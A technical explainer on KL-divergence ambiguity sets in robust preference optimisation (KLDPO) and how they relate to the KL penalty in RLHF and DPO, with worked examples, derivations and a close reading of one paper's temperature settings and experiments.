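# KL-divergence ambiguity sets in robust preference optimisation and their relation to the KL penalty in RLHF and DPO

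## Preference training, the KL penalty and the idea of an ambiguity set

After a language model has learned to predict text, post-training turns it into an assistant. Preference optimisation is the part of post-training that uses comparisons, in which people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. These people may want different things from the people who will use the model, and some of their labels may be wrong. Robust preference optimisation therefore trains the model against the worst distribution of preferences within a set distance of the one in the data. If that distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, the mathematics is almost the same as that of a penalty that ordinary preference training has used since at least 2019.

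### Comparisons and rewards

A language model gives a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy and write the probability as π(y|x). The term comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of preference data in which a user feels stressed at work and asks for advice. One candidate answer is mostly sympathy, with a reminder to breathe. The other tells the user to prioritise tasks and talk to a manager. Suppose, for illustration, that annotators who see both choose the sympathetic answer nine times in ten.

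The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, explains such a frequency by giving each response a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and tying the choice to the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Odds of nine to one correspond to a reward gap of ln 9, about 2.2. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change any prediction.

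Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to supply r for responses that nobody has rated. Each recorded pair has a winner y_w and a loser y_l, and training lowers the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which pushes the winner's score above the loser's. The preference labels are noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) chose the best of four texts themselves and agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on sentiment and summarisation tasks, where guessing would give 25%.

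### KL divergence with two outcomes

For distributions Q and P over the same outcomes, KL(Q || P) is the average under Q of log(Q/P). It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Say that a reference model gives the sympathetic and the practical answer 50% each, while a trained model gives them 90% and 10%. With natural logarithms,

KL(trained || reference) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

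Swapping the two models changes the sum to 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51, so KL is not a distance in the everyday sense. The average is taken over the first distribution, so an outcome that is common under the first and rare under the second adds a lot to the divergence, while the reverse case adds little.

If the reference gives the practical answer probability zero and the trained model gives it even 1%, KL(policy || reference) is infinite, because the sum contains 0.01 ln(0.01/0). KL(reference || policy) for the same two models is only 0.01. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states the general condition that KL(policy || reference) is finite only if the policy puts no mass where the reference has none. A language model's output layer normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, and theoretical work such as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026)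 assumes that the starting model gives every response some probability. As long as the reference probability is above zero, the divergence grows slowly as that probability shrinks. If the trained model gives the practical answer 10%, each tenfold cut in an already small reference probability adds only about 0.23 to the divergence.

### The penalised objective and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to earn high reward while it stays near a fixed reference policy, π_ref. The reference is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a round of training on example answers. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

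E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x)), with y drawn from π.

The coefficient β is a price, the amount of reward that one unit of divergence costs. Its size means something only beside the scale of the rewards, since multiplying both by the same constant leaves the best policy where it was. Setting aside the limits of the network and the optimiser, that best policy has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

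where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. In the running example, with a 50/50 reference and a reward gap of ln 9, the formula gives odds of 9^(1/β) in favour of sympathy. At β = 1 the policy reproduces the annotators' nine to one, and at β = 2 it is milder than they are, at three to one. At β = 0.5 the odds are already 81 to one, and at β = 0.1 about 3.5 billion to one. A small β turns a majority taste into a near certainty.

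Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes the formula hard to use directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round it. Solved for the reward, the formula reads r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the awkward last term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

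−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

averaged over the recorded pairs. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It is the reward model's logistic loss again, with β log(π/π_ref), the implicit reward, in the place of r. Training needs no separate reward network and no sampling from the model along the way. In the example the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by ln 9, and that gives the same odds of 9^(1/β) as before.

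Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of ln 2. Each step then makes winners more probable and losers less probable, most strongly for the pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The DPO loss has no separate KL term, but it includes the penalty through β and the ratio to the reference policy. The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that DPO has since become a standard alternative to RLHF for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

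### Why the penalty exists and who still uses it

A reward model learns from responses generated by an earlier policy. As RL raises the score, the policy begins to generate different responses, for which the reward model has little training data. Ziegler and colleagues added the KL penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. They also used it to preserve variety, as an entropy bonus does, and to keep the text coherent in their style tasks, because they had asked people to judge only style. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), uses the penalty to limit overoptimisation, which means raising the score of an imperfect reward model past the point where true quality improves.

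Ziegler and colleagues also tried to address the cause of the problem by collecting new comparisons on the current policy's own output and retraining the reward model. On one summarisation task, labellers preferred the policy trained this way 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's texts. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β continually to hit a target KL. One can therefore fix either the penalty coefficient or the amount of divergence allowed, and the designer of an ambiguity set faces the same choice.

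RLHF with a learned reward still normally includes the KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it for the original reason, that the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. To train models for reasoning, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Many of them drop the penalty because there is no learned reward model to exploit. The Allen Institute for AI removed it from the RL stage of its open Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this as common practice that led to neither over-optimisation nor instability. Zhipu AI removed it from the reasoning stage of *GLM-5* (2026) to speed up improvement.

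Academic experiments often do the same. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets the KL coefficient to 0, giving the reason that the penalty can hurt when the reward signal is exact. *Frontier Learning* (2026) sets it to 0 by default and to 0.0001 in the longest runs, to keep them stable. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that 0.04 is a common value when RLVR does use a penalty.

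The KL penalty is better described as optional than obsolete. DeepSeek kept a KL term in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and found that the best strength varied by domain. Some domains, including mathematics, could do better with a weak penalty or none. In *ReLaX*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the term selectively because it steadies training but slows convergence. A reliable checker removes only one of the reasons for a penalty. In the Allen Institute's earlier experiments with verifiable rewards, reported in *Tulu 3* (2024), a lower β let the model drift further and typically reduced its average score, though one setting showed the opposite.

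In two papers, a KL penalty helped keep training stable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, collapsed without the KL term when the only reward was rare and came at the end. That term pulled the policy towards a recent snapshot of itself, so the result provides little evidence about the value of an SFT reference. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) measured divergence from the initial model and found that the penalty can stabilise asynchronous training, in which the copy of the model that generates responses lags behind the copy that learns from them.

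Shah and colleagues also give a reason for caution in comparing values of β across training recipes. Computing the KL divergence over all possible responses is infeasible, so programs estimate it from samples. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, RLHF code traditionally subtracts the estimate from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. Shah and colleagues show that the usual GRPO version gives a biased gradient, so it does not optimise the stated objective. If the simplest estimator is added to the loss instead, its expected gradient is zero, so on average it applies no penalty. The exact solution above holds for the stated objective, but a given training run may optimise a different one.

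Even pipelines without a KL penalty in their RL stage tend to use a reference somewhere. Olmo-3-7B-Think was trained with DPO as well as SFT and RLVR (*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, 2026), and DPO's objective includes a reference policy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes merging specialist models by minimising a weighted sum of KL(policy || teacher), with more than ten specialists as the teachers. The specialists are the centres of the divergence, and the objective has no reward term.

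### An ambiguity set around the preference data

None of this helps with the doubt about whose preferences the data record. In the case Xu and colleagues describe, most annotators come from a population that values sympathy, and most users from one that values practical help. Ordinary RLHF or DPO produces a model that answers the stressed employee with sympathy and leaves most users dissatisfied. This would happen even if the reward model reproduced the annotators' judgements perfectly.

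Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) treats the distribution behind the training data, the nominal distribution P₀, as only roughly right. It draws a set of distributions around P₀ and picks the model whose worst expected loss over that set is smallest:

minimise over π the largest E_Q[loss] among all Q with KL(Q || P₀) ≤ ρ.

One can picture an adversary who reweights the comparisons, within the limit ρ, to hurt the current model most. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term ambiguity set for the distributions this adversary can reach, and Xu and colleagues call it an uncertainty set. Other distance measures can replace KL. Xu and colleagues build one robust version of DPO on KL, called KLDPO, and another on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move.

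In the running example, the annotators favour sympathy nine to one, so a radius ρ of 0.1 admits populations in which up to about 26% prefer the practical answer. An evenly split population has a divergence of 0.51 from the annotators, and one in which 70% want practical help has a divergence of 1.03. Suppose we train DPO on this single pair of answers against the worst case, with β = 1 and the 50/50 reference. At ρ = 0.1, the policy's odds in favour of sympathy fall from nine to one to about 2.9 to one. At ρ = 0.51, they are even, which matches the reference. They stay even at larger radii because the set then includes populations with a majority for either answer, so favouring one would raise the worst-case loss. The robust model therefore never favours the practical answer, even though most users want it.

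Plain DPO reaches the same 2.9 to one without an ambiguity set if β rises from 1 to about 2.07. In this small example, guarding against the wrong annotators therefore produces the same model as a stronger pull towards the reference policy. However, the two KL terms apply to different distributions. The penalty discourages the policy being trained from moving away from the reference policy, which is a distribution over responses. The ambiguity set limits how far an adversary can shift the distribution over comparisons from the preference data. Both problems lead to weights of the form exp(score/temperature), but this similarity doesn't settle whether the two terms have the same effect in general.

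## How a KL ambiguity set becomes an exponential reweighting

Hold the policy fixed for now and consider only the adversary. Every recorded comparison z has a loss ℓ(z), such as the DPO loss, and the adversary looks for the distribution Q that makes the average loss largest while KL(Q || P₀) stays at or below ρ. With ten thousand comparisons, that means choosing ten thousand weights. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reduced the problem to a search over one positive number, the temperature τ:

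largest E_Q[ℓ] with KL(Q || P₀) ≤ ρ  =  minimum over τ of { τ log E_P₀[exp(ℓ/τ)] + τρ }.

The right-hand side needs only averages over the nominal distribution. The worst Q is an exponential tilt of that distribution,

Q_τ(z) = P₀(z) exp(ℓ(z)/τ) / E_P₀[exp(ℓ/τ)],

at the τ that gives the minimum.

### From a limit to a price

Hu and Hong first write Q in terms of the ratio L(z) = Q(z)/P₀(z), the factor by which the adversary raises or lowers the weight of z. The expected loss is then E_P₀[Lℓ] and the divergence is E_P₀[L log L]. The first is linear in L and the second is convex, so every local maximum is global, and a penalty on the divergence, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, can replace the limit on it.

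Suppose the adversary may choose any Q at all, but pays τ for each unit of divergence above ρ and receives τ for each unit left unused. The payoff is then

E_Q[ℓ] − τ (KL(Q || P₀) − ρ).

For any Q inside the ambiguity set, the bracket is zero or negative, so the payoff is at least E_Q[ℓ]. The highest payoff over all Q is therefore at least the worst expected loss inside the set. Every positive τ gives such an upper bound, and the lowest of these bounds is the most informative.

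To find the bound for a given τ, take the logarithm of the tilt and rearrange:

ℓ(z) = τ log(Q_τ(z)/P₀(z)) + τ log E_P₀[exp(ℓ/τ)].

Now average both sides under an arbitrary Q and subtract τ KL(Q || P₀). The result is

E_Q[ℓ] − τ KL(Q || P₀) = τ log E_P₀[exp(ℓ/τ)] − τ KL(Q || Q_τ).

Only the last term on the right depends on Q. It is never positive and is zero only when Q equals Q_τ. The tilt Q_τ is therefore the adversary's unique best choice for that value of τ, and any other Q gives a value lower by exactly τ KL(Q || Q_τ). *Information on trajectories* (2026) uses the same identity to prove a general version of the result. Adding back the constant τρ gives the expression that Hu and Hong minimise.

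The lowest bound is the true maximum. The derivative of the bound with respect to τ is ρ − KL(Q_τ || P₀), which is negative when τ is small, because the tilt then diverges far from P₀, and positive when τ is large. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so the tilt's divergence is exactly ρ. The tilt therefore belongs to the ambiguity set and incurs no penalty, so its expected loss equals the bound. Since no Q in the set can exceed the bound, this is the maximum. If ρ is so large that no tilt reaches it, the minimum lies at τ = 0 instead, and the adversary puts all the weight on the comparisons with the largest loss.

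Training can minimise over the policy and τ together, so robustness adds a single variable to the problem. Hu and Hong conclude that KL-robust problems are often no more complex than the original problems. At a fixed τ, the gradient of τ log E_P₀[exp(ℓ/τ)] with respect to the model's parameters is the average of the ordinary gradients under the tilted weights, so a robust training step is an ordinary step that gives high-loss comparisons more weight.

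### Four pairs, worked in full

In a small example, four comparisons have equal weight and DPO losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 2.3. The DPO loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the recorded choice, so these losses correspond to probabilities of about 90%, 74%, 50% and 10%. The implicit reward favours the annotators' choice in the first two pairs, is about evenly split on the third and strongly favours the rejected response in the fourth. The mean loss is 0.85.

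At τ = 1 the exponentials of the losses are 1.11, 1.35, 2.01 and 9.97, and they add up to 14.44. Dividing each by the sum gives the adversary's weights, about 0.08, 0.09, 0.14 and 0.69. The fourth pair goes from a quarter of the weight to more than two thirds. The expected loss under the new weights is

0.08 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.14 × 0.7 + 0.69 × 2.3 ≈ 1.72,

about twice the ordinary mean. The divergence of these weights from equal weights is 0.44 nats, the nat being the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.

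The formula gives the same answer without using the weights. The average of the four exponentials is 3.61, and its logarithm is 1.28. Adding τρ = 0.44 gives 1.72. Other temperatures give weaker bounds at this radius, such as 1.93 at τ = 2 and 1.86 at τ = 0.5.

A larger radius helps the adversary only up to a point. Putting all the weight on the fourth pair gives an expected loss of 2.3 at a divergence of log 4, or 1.39 nats. No reweighting of these four pairs gives a higher expected loss, so increasing the radius beyond log 4 changes nothing. Hu and Hong prove more generally that if the largest loss has probability κ under P₀, the optimal temperature reaches zero once ρ is at least log(1/κ). If two of the four pairs shared the largest loss, the adversary would need a radius of only log 2. Whatever the losses, the divergence of any distribution over the same outcomes from a discrete centre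 is at most log(1/p), where p is the centre's smallest probability. For four equally weighted pairs, this bound is also log 4.

### Where the formula comes from

The result for a fixed price is much older than its use in machine learning, and writers don't agree on its name. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) calls it the Donsker-Varadhan formula, after a paper of 1975, and writes it as

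log E_P[e^f] = the largest value over Q of { E_Q[f] − KL(Q || P) }.

Setting f = ℓ/τ and multiplying by τ gives the version above. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the same name to the reverse formula, in which KL(Q || P) is the largest value of E_Q[f] − log E_P[e^f] over bounded functions f. *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences* (2020) also reserves the name for this reverse formula and calls the other one the Gibbs variational principle. Physicists call the tilt the Gibbs distribution. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) proves that it is the only maximiser when the set of outcomes is finite.

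Its use as a guard against a wrong model comes from control theory and economics. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) study a decision maker who doubts their model of the economy. A malevolent second player chooses among alternative models that would be hard to tell apart from the original on limited data. In the penalty problem, this player is penalised in proportion to the KL divergence, and in the constraint problem, the divergence must stay within a fixed limit. The decision maker in this literature maximises utility, so the tilt has a minus sign and moves probability towards states with low utility. Hansen and Sargent derive the tilt in a few lines in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* by setting a derivative to zero.

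Hu and Hong credit Hansen and Sargent with the penalised problem. Their own contribution was to optimise the temperature together with the decision, and to prove that the KL penalty and the KL constraint then give the same value for both discrete and continuous distributions, provided the losses have light enough tails.

The expression τ log E_P₀[exp(ℓ/τ)] also makes sense without an adversary. A decision maker who trusts the model completely, but weighs large losses more than proportionally, might minimise the average of exp(ℓ/τ) directly. Hansen and colleagues trace this connection to Jacobson (1973) and Whittle (1981), who showed that such risk-sensitive rules also solve a robust penalty problem. An observer who sees only the decisions therefore can't tell whether the decision maker distrusts the model or dislikes risk. Similarly, the objective of a language model trained on the tilted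 weights can be read as robustness to a change of population or, equally well, as aversion to large losses on the original population.

### Small radii and the variance of the loss

At high temperatures the exponential is nearly flat over the range of the losses, and a series expansion gives

τ log E_P₀[exp(ℓ/τ)] ≈ mean + variance/(2τ).

Hansen and colleagues have the same correction, a variance multiplied by one over twice the price, in their continuous-time problem. Adding τρ and minimising over τ gives τ = √(variance/(2ρ)) and a robust loss of about

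mean + √(2ρ × variance).

For a small ambiguity set, then, distributional robustness amounts to a penalty on the standard deviation of the loss. The variance of the four losses is 0.7475. At a radius of 0.44, the approximation gives 0.85 + 0.81 = 1.66, while the exact value is 1.72. The table compares the approximate and exact values for several temperatures.

| Temperature τ | Weight on the worst pair | Radius used (nats) | Exact robust loss | Variance approximation |
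|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.016 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 1.72 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 2.18 | 2.12 |
| towards 0 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 2.30 | 2.29 |

In the middle rows the approximation is too low because it leaves out skew. Three of the losses lie below the mean and one far above it, and the exponential gives that one more weight than the variance alone accounts for. The near agreement in the last row is a coincidence. At a radius of 2 the approximation gives 2.58, more than the loss on any of the four pairs, while the exact value stays at 2.3.

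### Fixed radius or fixed temperature

For a given set of losses, choosing ρ is equivalent to choosing τ. But the losses change during training, so holding ρ constant is not equivalent to holding τ constant.

Suppose that training improves the policy until the four losses are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If the temperature τ stays at 1, the weight on the worst pair falls from 0.69 to 0.33 and the radius used falls from 0.44 to about 0.02. The robust loss is 0.64, only slightly above the mean of 0.60. At a fixed temperature, the reweighting weakens as the losses become equal. If the radius stays at 0.44 instead, the temperature has to fall to about 0.21, which keeps 68% of the weight on the worst pair and gives a robust loss of 0.78.

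If every loss becomes ten times larger and the radius is fixed, the adversary's weights do not change, because the matching temperature also becomes ten times larger. If the temperature τ is fixed instead, the weights become far more extreme. The value of τ is therefore a poor measure of robustness unless the spread of the losses is known.

Xu and colleagues define the KLDPO objective with a radius ρ, but their algorithm uses a fixed τ. It also subtracts the average loss inside the exponential, which has no effect once the weights are normalised. For their larger Llama models they set τ to 0.005 or 0.01. At 0.005, if one pair's loss is 0.01 higher than another's, it gets about 7.4 times as much weight. Unless the losses are almost equal, this comes close to training only on the example with the highest loss. For n examples with equal nominal weight, the radius in use is log n minus the entropy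 of the adversary's weights. This radius can't exceed log n, so if the weights are computed within small batches, the batch size also limits the adversary.

A fixed radius fits the stated purpose better than a fixed temperature, although a fixed temperature is easier to run because it needs no search for τ at each step. If the worry is that future users differ from the annotators, there is no reason to consider a smaller range of populations because the model has improved on the training data. With a fixed temperature, the set of populations changes with each new policy.

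Every solution of the constraint problem also solves the penalty problem for some penalty weight. For the converse, Hansen and colleagues need to assume that minimising and maximising in either order gives the same value. Convexity usually ensures this, but the loss of a neural network isn't convex in its parameters. A policy trained at a fixed temperature may therefore not solve the constraint problem for any fixed radius.

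Choosing a sensible radius is hard. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, den Hertog, De Waegenaere and colleagues (2011) show that KL sets and their relatives arise naturally as confidence sets for unknown probabilities. Hu and Hong had no such result for continuous distributions and listed the lack of practical guidance among the limitations of their approach. A confidence set also accounts only for how far a sample may lie from the population that produced it. A model's users may belong to a different population from its annotators, and sampling more annotators doesn't bring the two populations closer.

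A radius can be interpreted as the share of the data the adversary could discard. Spreading the weight evenly over a fraction a of the comparisons gives a divergence of log(1/a). A radius of 0.44 therefore lets the adversary ignore about 35% of a large dataset and weight the rest equally, though the exponential tilt does more damage within the same radius.

Hu and Hong give their formula a second interpretation by showing that it coincides with a known bound on the probability of large losses. Under the original P₀, the probability that a loss exceeds the robust loss is at most e^(−ρ), which is about 5% for a radius of 3. The bound is often loose. For the four pairs at radius 0.44, it is 65%, while the true probability is 25%.

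### Two conditions

The derivation divides by P₀(z) and assumes that E_P₀[exp(ℓ/τ)] is finite, and each step hides a condition.

Q cannot put mass where P₀ has none. The tilt multiplies each nominal weight by a finite positive factor, so a comparison with zero weight stays at zero however badly the model would do on it. Around a finite dataset, the adversary can only make recorded comparisons count for more or less. It can't introduce a new prompt, and it can't reverse a label unless the data also contain the same pair with the opposite label. Hu and Hong note that the worst-case distribution has the same support as the nominal one as long as τ is above zero, so the tilt never removes a comparison entirely either.

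Whether the adversary can put mass on comparisons that never occur in the data depends on the order of the arguments in the divergence. Kuhn and colleagues also describe the reversed set, KL(P₀ || Q) ≤ ρ, which they call a likelihood ambiguity set. At a radius of 0.44, the adversary could place about 35% of the mass on such a comparison. Q must instead keep some mass on everything that P₀ supports.

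The second condition is that the average E_P₀[exp(ℓ/τ)] is finite for at least one positive τ, which means that the upper tail of the loss must decay at least exponentially under P₀. Hu and Hong prove that if this average is infinite for every positive τ, the worst-case expected loss is infinite at every positive radius.

Suppose a loss exceeds R with probability 1/R² for every R above 1, so its mean is only 2. An adversary can take the distribution conditional on the loss exceeding R and mix it into the original with weight ε. This raises the expected loss to at least εR, at a divergence of no more than ε log(R²). With a radius of ρ = 0.01 and R equal to one million, ε can be about 0.00036, which gives an expected loss above 360. With R equal to one billion, ε falls only to 0.00024 and the expected loss exceeds 240,000. The worst case is infinite because, for a given ε, the divergence grows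 with the logarithm of R while the increase in expected loss grows in proportion to R. With an exponentially thin tail, the divergence also grows in proportion to R, and the worst case stays finite.

Any finite dataset meets the condition, because its largest loss is finite. Hu and Hong show that the sample version of the formula converges to the true one as the data grow, provided the condition holds for the distribution behind the data. If that distribution's tail is too heavy for the condition to hold, the robust loss computed from a sample is still finite, but it does not converge as the data grow.

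In one borderline case, the worst value is finite but no tilt attains it. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* avoids this case with a slightly stronger requirement, which in the notation here is that the average of |ℓ| exp(ℓ/τ) must also be finite.

### Chi-squared and Wasserstein sets

The exponential form is specific to KL, and other divergences give different worst-case reweightings. A chi-squared set limits the average of (L − 1)² under P₀. Its worst case reweights linearly, raising each weight in proportion to how far the loss lies above the mean. The largest expected loss is exactly mean + √(radius × variance), provided no weight would become negative. With a chi-squared radius of 0.88, twice the KL radius in the example, the four weights are about 0.05, 0.10, 0.21 and 0.64, and the expected loss is 1.66. The variance approximation for a KL set is thus the exact answer for a chi-squared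 set of twice the radius. The chi-squared worst case requires only a finite variance, whereas KL requires a finite exponential moment, but both are restricted to the support of P₀.

In a Wasserstein set, the adversary moves data points instead of reweighting them, with a penalty proportional to the distance moved. It can therefore create comparisons that nobody recorded, but the method needs a meaningful distance between comparisons, whereas KL does not depend on how similar two prompts are. The formula that Kuhn and colleagues give still includes a multiplier times the radius, but it replaces the logarithm and exponential with an average, over the data, of the worst loss near each point after subtracting the penalty for moving there. Xu and colleagues approximate the Wasserstein version by adding a penalty to the DPO loss, proportional to the typical size of the loss's gradient with respect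 to the data. This discourages policies whose loss would change sharply if a comparison changed slightly, and it leaves the comparisons equally weighted.

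## KL ambiguity sets around preference data

In the example of the stressed employee, the adversary could change only the share of people who prefer the practical answer. A real preference record consists of a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label c for the response the annotator preferred. Xu and colleagues model a record as the outcome of three random steps. A prompt is drawn from some distribution of prompts, a fixed model (usually the SFT model) writes two responses independently, and an annotator chooses between them with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The nominal distribution P₀ is the joint distribution over all three steps, and the ambiguity set in KLDPO contains every distribution Q over complete records with KL(Q || P₀) ≤ ρ.

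### One budget for prompts, responses and labels

The chain rule for KL divergence splits the distance between Q and P₀ along the same steps:

KL(Q || P₀) = KL(Q(x) || P₀(x)) + E_Q[KL(Q(y₁, y₂|x) || P₀(y₁, y₂|x))] + E_Q[KL(Q(c|x, y₁, y₂) || P₀(c|x, y₁, y₂))].

Changes to prompts, responses and labels therefore all count towards the same limit ρ, and the adversary may use all of it on a small part of the data.

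Suppose that questions about stress at work make up 5% of the prompts, and that annotators favour sympathy over practical help nine to one on each of them. Reversing these odds gives a divergence of 0.8 ln 9, or 1.76 nats, on each such prompt. The label term averages over all prompts, so the reversal adds only 0.05 × 1.76 ≈ 0.09 to the total. If nothing else changes, a radius of 0.1 therefore admits a population in which 90% want practical help on these prompts. When this comparison was the whole dataset, the same radius admitted populations in which up to about 26% did. The adversary could instead use the 0.09 to raise the share of these prompts from 5% to about 16%. It can't do both, and raising the share would also make the reversal add more to the total, because Q supplies the weights in the average. At a share of 15%, the reversal would add 0.26.

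The radius of a joint set is thus a poor guide to how far opinion may shift on any single question. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) object to joint sets for a related reason: the adversary can put weight on very unlikely prompts or responses, so the policy has to guard against losses that hardly matter in practice. Calculation supports their objection, since at a radius of 0.1 the adversary can raise a type of prompt that occurs once in a million records to about 1.2% of the data, a 12,000-fold increase.

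If the reference policy wrote the recorded responses and Q replaces them with independent draws from the policy in training, the response term is 2 KL(policy || reference), averaged over prompts, because each record holds two responses. A joint set of radius ρ therefore includes the comparisons that any policy within ρ/2 of the reference would generate, judged by the same annotators. In this one case, the ambiguity set and the KL penalty measure the same divergence. The penalty lowers the policy's objective as that divergence grows, while the ambiguity set lets the adversary use up to ρ/2 of it without any penalty.

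### What a finite dataset takes away

P₀ is unknown, so training centres the ambiguity set on the empirical distribution of the dataset, and the adversary can then only reweight the records. Most preference datasets contain each pair of responses once, with one label. The opposite label therefore has zero empirical probability, and reversing a label would make the label term of the KL divergence infinite.

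For a fixed policy, reweighting examples can raise the expected loss as much as reversing labels would. In a dataset of 1,000 different questions about stress, each labelled once, 900 labels might favour sympathy and 100 practical help. The adversary can't reverse any of the 900, but it can give more weight to the 100. If the policy favours sympathy to the same degree on every question, the expected loss is the same as if the adversary had reversed enough of the 900 labels to give practical help the same total weight.

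This equivalence fails during training because the policy changes. A large network can memorise individual records and reach a low loss on all 1,000, including the dissenting ones. The adversary then has no high-loss records to upweight, so the robust loss on the dataset is low. It may still be high under P₀, where a new question on the same subject could draw either label. The protection also fails if the dataset contains no dissent, for instance because a reward model scored both responses and always marked the higher-scoring one as the winner. How well a KL set around recorded data protects against a change in preferences therefore depends on whether the data already contain the minority view.

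### The KLDPO algorithm and its temperature

At each step, KLDPO applies the exponential tilt to the DPO losses in the batch, using a fixed, user-chosen temperature τ, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. Xu and colleagues also bound the error from a finite sample, and their bound shrinks more slowly than the one for plain DPO.

The highest temperature in the experiments is 1,000 times the lowest. The table shows how each temperature affects two pairs whose losses differ by 0.1.

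| Experiment | Temperature τ | Weight of the worse pair relative to the better |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM mixtures, Llama 1B | 5 | 1.02 |
| ArmoRM mixtures, Llama 1B | 1 | 1.1 |
| Emotion, GPT-2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Leaderboard, Llama 1B | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Leaderboard, Llama 1B | 0.05 | 7.4 |
| Leaderboard, Llama 8B | 0.01 | 22,000 |
| Leaderboard, Llama 3B and 8B | 0.005 | 485 million |

Whether the ratio of 485 million (e²⁰) is absurd depends on how far apart the losses are, which depends on β. The Llama runs use β = 0.01, which brings the losses closer together. At the start of training, all pairs have the same loss and therefore equal weight. Near that point, each one-nat fall in the log-ratio gap between winner and loser raises a pair's loss by only about 0.005, so a loss difference of 0.1 corresponds to about 20 nats. Over a 500-token response, this is 0.04 nats per token, which is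 not a large change for a model in training.

The small β explains why Xu and colleagues needed a small τ to see any effect. Even so, a single pair can easily dominate a batch. In their effective batch of 128 pairs for the Llama models, a pair whose loss is 0.03 above that of the other 127 receives 76% of the weight at τ = 0.005. The divergence from equal weights is then 3.1 nats, the same as discarding 96% of the batch and weighting the rest equally.

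Xu and colleagues mention no cap on the weights in their appendix. In the emotion runs, they limit the norm of the gradient to 10, which restricts the size of a step but not the share of it that comes from one pair. The weights sum to one. Because each processor sees only a few examples, Xu and colleagues collect the losses from all processors before computing the weights. They say this is needed for an accurate average loss, but the average cancels when the weights are normalised, so collecting the losses matters only if the normalising sum also runs over the whole batch. If each of the eight processors normalised its own 16 or fewer pairs, the divergence could not exceed ln 16, or 2.8 nats.

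At the other end of the table, τ = 5 with β = 0.01 is nearly identical to plain DPO. Even a pair whose loss is higher by 1 gets only 1.2 times the weight, and a loss that high requires a log-ratio gap of about 150 nats in the wrong direction.

### Tests under shifted preferences

The emotion experiment is the most direct test of what KLDPO is for. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue short texts. A classifier scored each continuation for anger and for fear, and the reward was

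r(α) = α × anger + (1 − α) × fear.

The preference labels were produced at α = 0.1, which puts most of the weight on fear, and the trained models were evaluated from α = 0 to α = 1. A second version combined the two scores geometrically. DPO did best where the test mixture was close to the training mixture and got worse as the weight moved towards anger. KLDPO, at temperatures from 0.5 to 1, performed roughly the same across the range and beat DPO under the shift.

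In the version with the formula above, a model's average score is a straight line in α, running from its average fear score at α = 0 to its average anger score at α = 1. These two averages determine the whole curve, and a flatter curve means that they are closer together. The adversary in KLDPO could well have caused the flattening. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so two rewards never differ by more than 1, and a Bradley-Terry annotator picks the text with the higher reward at most 73% of the time. If the labels are drawn this way, as the main text of the paper describes, many of them favour the text with the lower reward, and KLDPO gives those records more weight.

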